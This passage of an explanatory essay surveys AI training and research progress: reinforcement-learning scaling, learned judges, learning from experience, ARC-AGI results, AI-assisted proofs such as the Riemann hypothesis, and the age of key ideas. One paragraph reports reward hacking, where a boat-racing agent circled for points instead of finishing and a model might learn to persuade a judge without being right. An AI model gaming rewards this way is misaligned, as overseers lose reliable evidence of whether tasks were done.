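Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training helps unevenly on other tasks, so it does not fully make up for the lack of a checker in other subjects. On many tasks outside mathematics, the same training improved either a Qwen model or a Gemma model and made the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. All of these tests have a scoring rule, so the results are little evidence about work such as negotiating a contract or managing a team.

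The obvious substitute for a checker is a learned judge. For years, developers have trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers and used the models' scores as rewards. A newer method gives a language model a rubric. For a medical question, a doctor might list ten things a good answer should include, and the model marks whether the answer includes each one. Ten marks carry more information than a single pass or fail. But expert knowledge is expensive to collect. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for one model's health answers.

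Training also amplifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives a confident but wrong answer 0.9 when the group's average is 0.5, the update makes answers of that kind more likely. Even simple scoring rules have this problem. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agents learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A judge that reads prose is probably easier to exploit, since a model can learn to write persuasively without being right. And if the judge can't distinguish a good business plan from an excellent one, both get the same score and training doesn't favor the better plan.

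### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve, because a success rate can't rise above 100%:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, nine times C_mid gives 90% of the gain and 99 times gives 99%. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the second half. Many changes in method affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

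These gains can be predictable and still require too much compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that they soon would. He read the slopes off two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. With 100 times more test-time compute, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Combining this with earlier estimates, Ord concluded that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

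Ord argued that laboratories at first gained a lot for the compute they added only because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the compute used in pretraining, doing ten times as much of it raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought that leading laboratories were close to this point and that one more tenfold increase would be the last to add little to the total.

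Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes much of this. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its charts, and Ord's slopes come from only a few points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common alternative, though with much less compute than o1 used. If the slope doubles, Ord's factor of 10,000 falls to 100.

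Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

Later results support Ord's description of the curve better than his forecast. Meta reports that Muse Spark's success rate on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on tasks kept out of training. Linear growth on that scale means diminishing returns, because each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. But the leading score on Epoch's capabilities index was still ahead of its trend in November 2026. Better pretraining and software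 may account for part of that.

Shen and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Pretraining still mattered a great deal, because models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

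### Agents that learn from their own experience

All these methods need tasks, and laboratories pay people to make many of those tasks. Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which sell human data and practice environments, each have annual revenue above $1 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*.

A model could also write tasks for itself. It learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, so developers can reward a task-writing model for producing tasks of that difficulty. In mathematics and programming, a program can still check the answers. In other fields, the model has to judge the answers as well as write the tasks, so a mistaken belief could distort both the tasks and the judgments.

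Games avoid this problem through self-play, because the rules decide who won and the opponent improves along with the player. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and learned to beat the best chess programs without seeing a human game. It could start this way because even random chess games end in a result, whereas random text almost never solves a task. StarCraft II was already too complex to learn from scratch. AlphaStar first had to imitate human games and then needed 60,000 years of self-play, according to *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. By the essay's calculation, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

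David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue in "The Era of Experience" that agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes the piece as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book. Their agents would live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, and act in the world through more than dialogue. Rewards would come from the effects of an agent's actions, whereas today a person or a judge often rates an answer before its effects are known. The agents would also plan and reason about their experience, and not only in human terms. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this.

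Rewards based on real-world outcomes would help where no checker exists. A judge who reads a training plan can only guess whether it will work, but a runner's times three months later are evidence of whether it did. These rewards make credit assignment harder because they arrive late and depend on many things besides the agent's actions. A group of 16 attempts would also need 16 runners. Practice inside a world model could supply some of the experience without real trials, if the model's predictions were good enough.

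Both men have since founded companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to build superintelligence without imitating any human data, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and had no product when Transformer profiled it. By September it was valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It plans to train its "superlearners" on NVIDIA chips rented from Google Cloud, according to Adshead (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

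Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake" and that Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The two companies agree about human data but are taking very different approaches to compute.

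### Carmack's Atari robot

Before founding Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed worked with John Carmack at Keen Technologies on a small test of learning in real time. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which Carmack argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, which pause while the agent chooses an action. His alternative was a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick and watches the screen through a camera.

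Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, describe the finished system, which costs less than $1,000 to build. About 165 milliseconds pass between an image appearing on the screen and the joystick responding, even before the time a neural network needs to choose an action. At the agent's 30 frames a second, that is a delay of about five frames. The agent learns a value function by comparing its estimates with the rewards of the next 12 frames plus its estimate of what follows:

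G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹¹r₁₂ + γ¹²V

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for only about 5% of its value, which suits a game like Pong better than a job that takes a week.

The robot learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in five and a half hours each. The researchers repeated every game at least four times, for nearly 145 hours in total, and never had to intervene. They then moved the trained agents to a second robot of identical design, and the agents did worse on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. The researchers let the agent keep learning on two of the games, and it improved again on the new robot in both.

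This is good evidence that an agent may need to keep learning after release even when its surroundings hardly change. It's weaker evidence about open-ended work, because the agent learned one game at a time with a small network, and markers on the screen showed exactly when it had scored, so it never had to learn without a checker.

### Old ideas and untested ones

Most of these ideas are decades old. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s. Sutton published the method behind the Atari agent's value function in 1988, and Ronald Williams published the basic policy gradient in 1992. Researchers only began training deep networks with reward models based on human preferences in 2017, and rubrics for language-model judges are more recent still.

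Policy gradients with verifiable rewards now work at frontier scale, and so do judges trained on human preferences. OpenAI used a value function to train InstructGPT in 2022, but the answers were short. None of the studies described here tests a value function on a frontier model whose attempts run to a million tokens. If one worked at that length, it would remove much of the credit-assignment problem without replacing the transformer, so it would count as an evolution of the paradigm.

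Learning almost everything from experience, without first imitating people, would be a paradigm shift. It has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but nobody has shown that it works for a general agent at any scale.

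## Learning from few examples and forming new concepts

Critics say that today's models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than people to reach the same skill. They also say that models only rearrange concepts people already had. The two criticisms are connected because a good concept often lets a learner succeed with only a few examples. For instance, somebody who understands mirror images can continue a mirrored pattern after seeing it once or twice.

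### How much experience driving takes

Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who must log 50 supervised hours before getting a driving licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads.

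That ratio overstates how much more practice the machine needs. Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars drove after they were already competent. The teenager also arrives with sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, or about 70,000 waking hours. At the same speed, 200 million miles take 6.7 million hours, so counting the teenager's waking hours lowers the ratio to about 95. Evolution supplied some of the teenager's skill as well. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world. A built-in talent for recognising faces, for example, doesn't help a person predict how a protein folds.

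Even a factor of 95 is large, and Waymo's system can do nothing except drive.

### Learning within a prompt

Language models need trillions of words in pretraining, but they can then learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 showed. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of this ability to attention units called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. If "red" follows the invented word "blicket" in a prompt, the model will be more likely to predict "red" when "blicket" appears again. Larger models seem to do something similar with looser patterns.

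Bayes's rule explains why a few examples can be enough:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

P(rule) is the probability the learner gave the rule before seeing any examples. Suppose that was one in a thousand for the correct rule, and each example rules out nine-tenths of the remaining alternatives. After three examples, the correct rule is about as likely as all the others together, and after five its probability is 99%. If it had started at one in a trillion, the learner would need twelve examples to reach even odds. A rule that started at zero would stay at zero however many examples the learner saw.

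Pretraining uses a very large amount of data to give a language model good initial guesses, which then let it learn from few examples. The criticism that language models need too many examples is therefore strongest for pretraining itself and for learning rules unlike anything in the training data.

### One puzzle and four ways to solve it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test for rules of that second kind, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid. Here is a simplified puzzle with one row of cells, where the digits stand for colours and 0 is blank:

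- 3 0 0 → 0 0 3
- 0 5 0 0 → 0 0 5 0
- 4 0 7 0 0 → ?

The first pair fits several rules. The coloured cell might move to the right end, it might move two places to the right, or the first and last cells might swap. None of these rules works for the second pair. Reversing the row works for both, so the answer is 0 0 7 0 4.

Program synthesis searches for a short program that turns each example input into its output. With ten basic operations, such as "reverse" and "shift right", there are 1,110 programs of up to three operations, and a computer can quickly try them all. There are about 11 billion programs of up to ten operations, so searching for longer programs requires a better way to choose which ones to try. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used GPT-4o to generate the candidates. The model wrote roughly 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, and the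 system kept those that reproduced the examples. It solved about half of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

The search also depends on its list of operations. If "reverse" is missing, each program that needs it has to build it from smaller steps. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, saves useful program fragments as new operations. If reversing takes six steps and twenty programs need it, writing it out each time takes 120 steps, while defining it once and calling it twenty times takes 26. This is a simple form of concept formation, because the system creates a new operation that makes its other solutions shorter.

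Test-time training, described earlier as a way for a model to learn from a long text as it reads, can also train a model to solve a single puzzle. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) made extra practice material from each puzzle's own examples. In the puzzle above, changing the colours gives new pairs that follow the same rule, such as 6 0 0 → 0 0 6. The model can also study one pair and practise predicting the other. The researchers trained a separate small add-on to the model's weights for each puzzle. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of a public set of puzzles with this method. When combined with program synthesis, it solved 62%, which is about the average person's score.

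Small recursive networks repeatedly revise a draft answer. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) keeps the puzzle x, a draft y and working notes z. It updates the notes several times, z ← f(x, y, z), then uses them to improve the draft, y ← f(y, z), and repeats the cycle. An early draft for our puzzle might be 0 0 0 0 4, with the 7 missing, and a later cycle could put it back. With only 7 million parameters, the model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. But its training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, so it too learned each puzzle in advance, and it can only solve puzzles.

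The fourth method, called neurosymbolic, joins a neural network to explicit rules or programs. Gary Marcus has long favoured this approach. In our puzzle, a language model might first propose moving the coloured cell to the right-hand end. A checker runs that rule on the second pair, gets 0 0 0 5 instead of 0 0 5 0, and returns the mismatch so the model can try again. This test is limited, because a program that only stored the two answers would also pass it but be useless on the third row. In mathematics the check is much stricter, because software such as Lean can verify every step of a proof.

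### What raised the ARC scores

Scaling up pretraining alone barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite using far more training compute. In December 2024, a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length and had included most of the public practice puzzles in its training.

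ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for machines. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that the released version of o3 scored 3%, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Models improved even faster on the third version, which uses unfamiliar games. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. The score depends on how few actions a system takes compared with people, so a model could finish some levels and still score near zero. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

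Some comparisons change only one thing, or nearly so:

| Test and model | Scores | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 preview | 75.7% → 87.5% | 172 times the test-time compute |
| ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% → 54% | Added software that drafts and revises answers |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% → 99.9% | Adapted setup |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% → 100% | Adapted setup |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.7% → 70.3% | Newer model, standard setup |

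On ARC-AGI-3, the setup made much more difference than the newer model, adding 30 to 37 points compared with fewer than 8. It can also be expensive. Adding software from the company Poetiq to Gemini 3 Pro raised the price of a puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

But if the standard setup stayed comparable, most of the rise since March came from better models. Scores on that setup went from under 1% to 62.7% by September, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It is much harder to tell whether scale or new training methods caused the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run and developers were also changing their post-training methods.

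The success of a small model is some evidence that training was important. An NVIDIA team won ARC Prize's 2025 contest with a model of only about 4 billion parameters. It scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, about eight times o3's score, although on a different hidden set of puzzles. The team trained the model on a large stock of artificial puzzles and then briefly on each test puzzle, for about 20 cents a puzzle.

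Such training also makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of sample efficiency. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, given a puzzle as digits with no mention of colours, used the test's usual colour code in its reasoning. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. In Bayesian terms, practice on thousands of similar puzzles raises P(rule) for the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like, so three examples are then enough. That is real learning from few examples, but it may not carry over to a subject where nobody has prepared the practice material.

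### The abstraction barrier

The second criticism concerns what a model does when no existing concept fits. Genewein and colleagues discuss what they call the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis by their coauthor Alexander Lerchner that AI trained mainly on the products of human thought may be unable to go beyond human concepts. People formed ideas such as force by dealing with the physical world and then put them into words. A language model gets the words after people have done that work. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce a new basic concept, because only something that experiences the world can connect symbols to the world.

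They imagine training a modern foundation model on as many tokens as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

This is probably right, but it asks a great deal. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687 and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so the same journey took the whole of physics 228 years and a huge number of experiments. A fairer test would be the first step, and part of that was within reach. In modern notation, a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates towards the centre at

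a = 4π²r / T²

Kepler's third law, from 1619, makes T² proportional to r³, where T is a planet's orbital period and r is its distance from the Sun. Christiaan Huygens published rules for circular motion in 1673 that are equivalent to making acceleration proportional to r/T². Combining the two makes the acceleration proportional to 1/r², the inverse-square law of gravity. A pre-Newtonian library would contain both, and several of Newton's contemporaries did reach the inverse-square law this way. Newton went much further, with general laws of motion and the insight that one force governs both the Moon and a falling apple. The main question is whether that further step was more recombination or something different in kind.

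DreamCoder started with arithmetic and basic operations on lists, built operations for vectors from them, and then used those to rediscover formulas such as Newton's second law. The vector operations were intermediate concepts that nobody had given it. But its developers chose which quantities to measure and supplied them as clean numbers, and Lerchner thinks this step matters most. A system given raw camera images would first have to discover that mass and acceleration were worth measuring.

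Genewein and colleagues also describe an "embodied bottleneck": even an AI that proposed new physical concepts quickly would have to test them at the speed of chemical reactions and living organisms. They suggest that getting past the barrier itself may require learning through interaction and reinforcement learning. They class this as a paradigm shift, so it could be a major roadblock.

It may not be a roadblock to AGI, however. They present it as an obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, and think it could keep a single system near human level. Hardly anyone invents a concept as important as force, so a machine that matches a typical person doesn't have to either. It does need to form more ordinary concepts, such as a category of customer complaint that nobody in the office has named yet.

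### What was new in the mathematics of late 2026

Yuan Cao, who left DeepMind to found the neurosymbolic company Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, in which more data makes the holes smaller but never closes them. He thinks models need an explicit graph of concepts that can change after training. His company's main demonstration is a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. This is weak evidence for his view, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced a similar design when Transformer's reporters asked, and scientists have published such designs for decades.

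Mathematics is a better test of whether language models can produce anything new. It doesn't test whether they can work from raw data, because the models start with definitions people wrote, and a proof checker, rather than an experiment, verifies their results.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

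(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where m is the number of conditions and O hides constant factors. What matters is log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero and so eventually falls below any fixed c. It does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables and is still about 0.31 when n has 309 digits. The result overturned a central assumption of the field without making real problems noticeably easier to solve.

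Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the result within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later. Anthropic also posted its own refutation, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for it before OpenAI's announcement. This suggests that the result could be reached with existing concepts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because calculus was also discovered twice and later simplified, and calculus was certainly a new concept.

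The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists had expected any such proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof relies on hidden connections between existing concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

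Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, working with Claude. Their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* outlines the argument. An exception to the hypothesis would make a certain weighted sum over the primes too large, and the proof shows that the sum stays below a limit over long stretches of numbers. Establishing that limit is the hard part, and it relies on chains of theta lifts, an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says that he steered the work towards such chains and that Claude suggested their length should grow as the square root of x, the size of the numbers in the sum. For primes up to a trillion, that means a chain of about a million lifts. Theta lifts were an old operation, but Alpöge expected the length of the chains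 to astonish other mathematicians.

Most early judgements also describe the proof as a combination of existing mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, thought the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

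In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another, both the highest figures of the five. The sorting was rough and automatic, and a longer proof can cover more fields simply because it has more steps. Still, Zador recalls that Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The second possibility seems to fit what happened, though in October Tao was still saying that the problem was beyond current AI.

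The verdict that the proof needed no new concepts is provisional, because people understand its easier parts best. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. If the proof contains a new concept, it is most likely in that bound.

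In at least one case, an expert saw something new in Claude's work. An earlier Claude paper, a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, made progress on the zeta function, the equation behind the distribution of the primes. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic described the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions can be true, because a new idea for solving a problem can be built entirely from old concepts.

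De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which these proofs have not. Their objection is about what proofs are for, and the theorem is still proved. But it suggests a practical test for a new concept, which is whether it simplifies other work. Calculus mattered because it shortened thousands of later arguments, as "reverse" shortened DreamCoder's programs. If mathematicians extract a construction from the 17 million lines, name it and use it to simplify other proofs, Claude will have helped to make a new concept as well as a new theorem.

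## How old the ideas behind past advances were

Researchers have already published methods that might close most of the gaps described so far, though they have tested many of them only on small models. The missing ideas are more likely to be in the literature already if earlier advances also came from old papers. Many did, but how old those ideas were depends heavily on how similar two methods must be to count as the same idea.

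### Eight techniques and two sets of dates

The table below covers eight techniques now common in frontier models. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so information and error signals can bypass the layer. A mixture of experts splits part of a network into many sub-networks and uses a few for each token. Distillation trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of a "teacher". Muon is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

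Each technique has two publication dates, one for the earliest recognisable version and one for a version close to today's.

| Technique | Earliest version | Close to today's | Early use in a leading language system | Gap in years | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1991 | 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 25 or 2 | Faster chips, more text, a sharper way of weighting words |
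| Residual connections | 1991 | 2015 | Google Translate, 2016 | 25 or 1 | Faster chips, use between layers as well as across time |
| Pretraining | 1991 | 2015 | GPT, 2018 | 27 or 3 | Large text collections, the transformer |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | Mixtral, 2023 | 32 or 6 | Running only a few experts per token, large clusters |
| Policy gradients | 1992 | 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 30 or 5 | Pretrained models, rewards learned from people's choices |
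| Distillation | 1991 | 2015 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2024 | 33 or 9 | Teachers large enough to be worth copying |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2017 | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 7 or 2 | Better pretrained models, reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
| Muon | 2015 | 2024 | Kimi K2, 2025 | 10 or 1 | A cheap approximation, fixes for instability |

The gap averages about 24 years from the earliest versions and less than 4 from the modern ones. Both sets of dates involve judgement. Four of the 1991 dates, all except the one for mixture of experts, come from Schmidhuber's essay about his own laboratory's work, *Deep Learning* (2019). The dates of first use are also uncertain, because companies don't always disclose their designs. Mixtral came out in December 2023, according to the timeline of open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).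 Press reports said GPT-4, released nine months earlier, was also a mixture of experts, but OpenAI never confirmed it.

Lack of scale best explains the long wait for distillation, since there is little point in compressing a small model. Most of the other techniques also needed a further idea. In the 1991 mixture of experts, for example, every expert processed every training input, so ten times as many experts required ten times as much computation. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made a language model run only a few experts for each token. Mixtral has eight experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs two for each token, so it gains capacity with little extra computation.

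### How LSTM took 24 years to reach a phone

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) shows what can happen during a long gap. It is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. Training must carry an error signal back through those steps, and in 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, showed why this usually fails. If each step multiplies the signal by w, T steps multiply it by w^T. Over 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the signal remains if w is 0.9, and it grows almost 14,000-fold if w is 1.1.

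Only w = 1 keeps the signal steady, so LSTM has a memory cell that carries its old content forward with a weight of exactly 1:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t g_t

Here g_t is the new content, and i_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that decides how much of it to let in.

Schmidhuber and Hochreiter described LSTM in a 1995 report. Reviewers rejected their first paper on it, and a journal published the method in 1997. The 1997 version could add to its memory but had no good way to clear it. In 1999 and 2000, Felix Gers and colleagues added a "forget gate", which multiplies the old memory by a factor that can shrink it to zero. Most later systems used the version with the forget gate.

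Speech recognition also needed a new training method, because a recording has many more moments than its transcript has letters, and nobody marks which moment belongs to which letter. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published a method that lets the network output a letter or a blank at every moment. It raises the total probability of all the outputs that reduce to the right text, so "cc-aat" and "c-a-tt" both count as "cat". LSTM networks trained this way won three handwriting competitions in 2009, and in 2015 they improved Google's speech recognition on Android phones. Google Translate adopted LSTM in 2016.

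Schmidhuber attributes much of the delay to cost, saying that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper after LSTM's early successes with language. This must be a large part of the explanation. But a laboratory with 2015 chips and only the 1997 LSTM paper would still have had to invent the forget gate and a way to train on unaligned speech.

### How Muon took nine months

In October 2024, Keller Jordan and other volunteers developed the Muon optimizer while competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* credits it to "a ragtag group of internet fanatics".

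A gradient for a matrix of weights usually pushes much harder in some directions than in others, so training can neglect the weak directions. Muon makes the pushes nearly equal. It first scales the gradient so that no push has a strength above 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that moves each strength s towards 1. The simplest formula of this kind is

s_new = 1.5s − 0.5s³

A strength of 1 stays at 1, and a strength of 0.1 reaches about 0.97 after seven rounds. Muon uses a faster variant that takes only five rounds. The formula uses multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly, and it works on the whole matrix, so Muon never has to calculate the separate strengths.

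In February 2025 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters. To make Muon work at that size, Moonshot's researchers had to shrink the weights slightly at every step and adjust the step size to the shape of each matrix. In larger models, some attention scores grew out of control, so the researchers added a rule that scaled down the responsible weights. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025.

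Muon spread quickly partly because a developer can replace the optimiser without changing the architecture or the data, and partly because Moonshot already had the chips for a large test. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that future ideas will also benefit from laboratories having already scaled up, since scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT.

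The newest ideas in the table have the shortest gaps, which seems to support this, but an idea from 2015 can't yet have a gap of 30 years. The table also leaves out any recent paper that won't matter until 2050, because nobody knows yet that it will matter.

### Who says the ideas already exist

John Carmack gave the best-known estimate of how many insights are still missing. In a 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said the field felt "a half-dozen more insights away" from matching biological agents. He expected the final AGI program to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He also thought some work from the 1970s to the 1990s might be useful, because many ideas from that time had failed only for lack of scale.

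A modern AI chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. A one-megahertz computer in 1980 could do roughly a million at best, so it would need about 2.7 million years to do what the chip does in a day. A failed experiment from 1980 is therefore poor evidence about what the same method could do now.

Carmack said that he had a couple of plausible candidates for the six insights and that nobody knew the whole path. He did not say that all six were in old papers. He didn't list them, so nobody can check how many remain. The reasoning models of 2024 might count as one.

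Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) go much further in *Munich 1991*, arguing that "virtually every core building block" of modern language models appeared within a few months of that year. Schmidhuber adds that it was obvious even then that such models were not enough for AGI. He thinks AGI also needs planning with world models, artificial curiosity, and systems that improve their own way of learning, and he had begun work on all of these by 1990. In The Information Bottleneck's podcast *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he also traces newer research to his early work. He links continual learning and test-time training to his work of 1991, and LeCun's JEPA to a method he published in 1992. If he is right, outlines of most current proposals have been in the literature for over thirty years.

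Other writers think a lack of data has usually held up advances. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* looked at six advances between 1994 and 2015, including Deep Blue's victory at chess and DeepMind's Atari player. On average, the main algorithm was 18 years old at the time of the advance, while the dataset was less than three. The essay suggests that the key algorithms have often already been published and need only a good dataset to show their value.

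This comparison is weaker than it looks. Developers often collect data for the task they are about to attempt, so the data would be new even if computing power had been the real obstacle. In five of the six cases, the developers also used what the essay calls a "variant" of the old algorithm, so some of the progress may have come from changes to the algorithm.

The essay, written in about 2016, also predicted that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write at length and pass standard exams within a few years, given the right data. GPT-4 could do both in 2023, but it used an architecture published in 2017 and far more computing power than anyone had used in 2016.

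A 2025 Freethink article similarly argues that the mechanisms behind four big breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough let models learn from a new source: labelled photographs, web text, human ratings, and answers that a program can check. It argues that GPT-4's architecture mattered less than its data, because another design would probably have worked too. The article mentions researchers who spent about a year adjusting an alternative to the transformer and got about the same performance from the same data. That is good evidence that two well-tuned designs can perform equally well, but it doesn't show that any design would work.

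### When an old idea is the same idea

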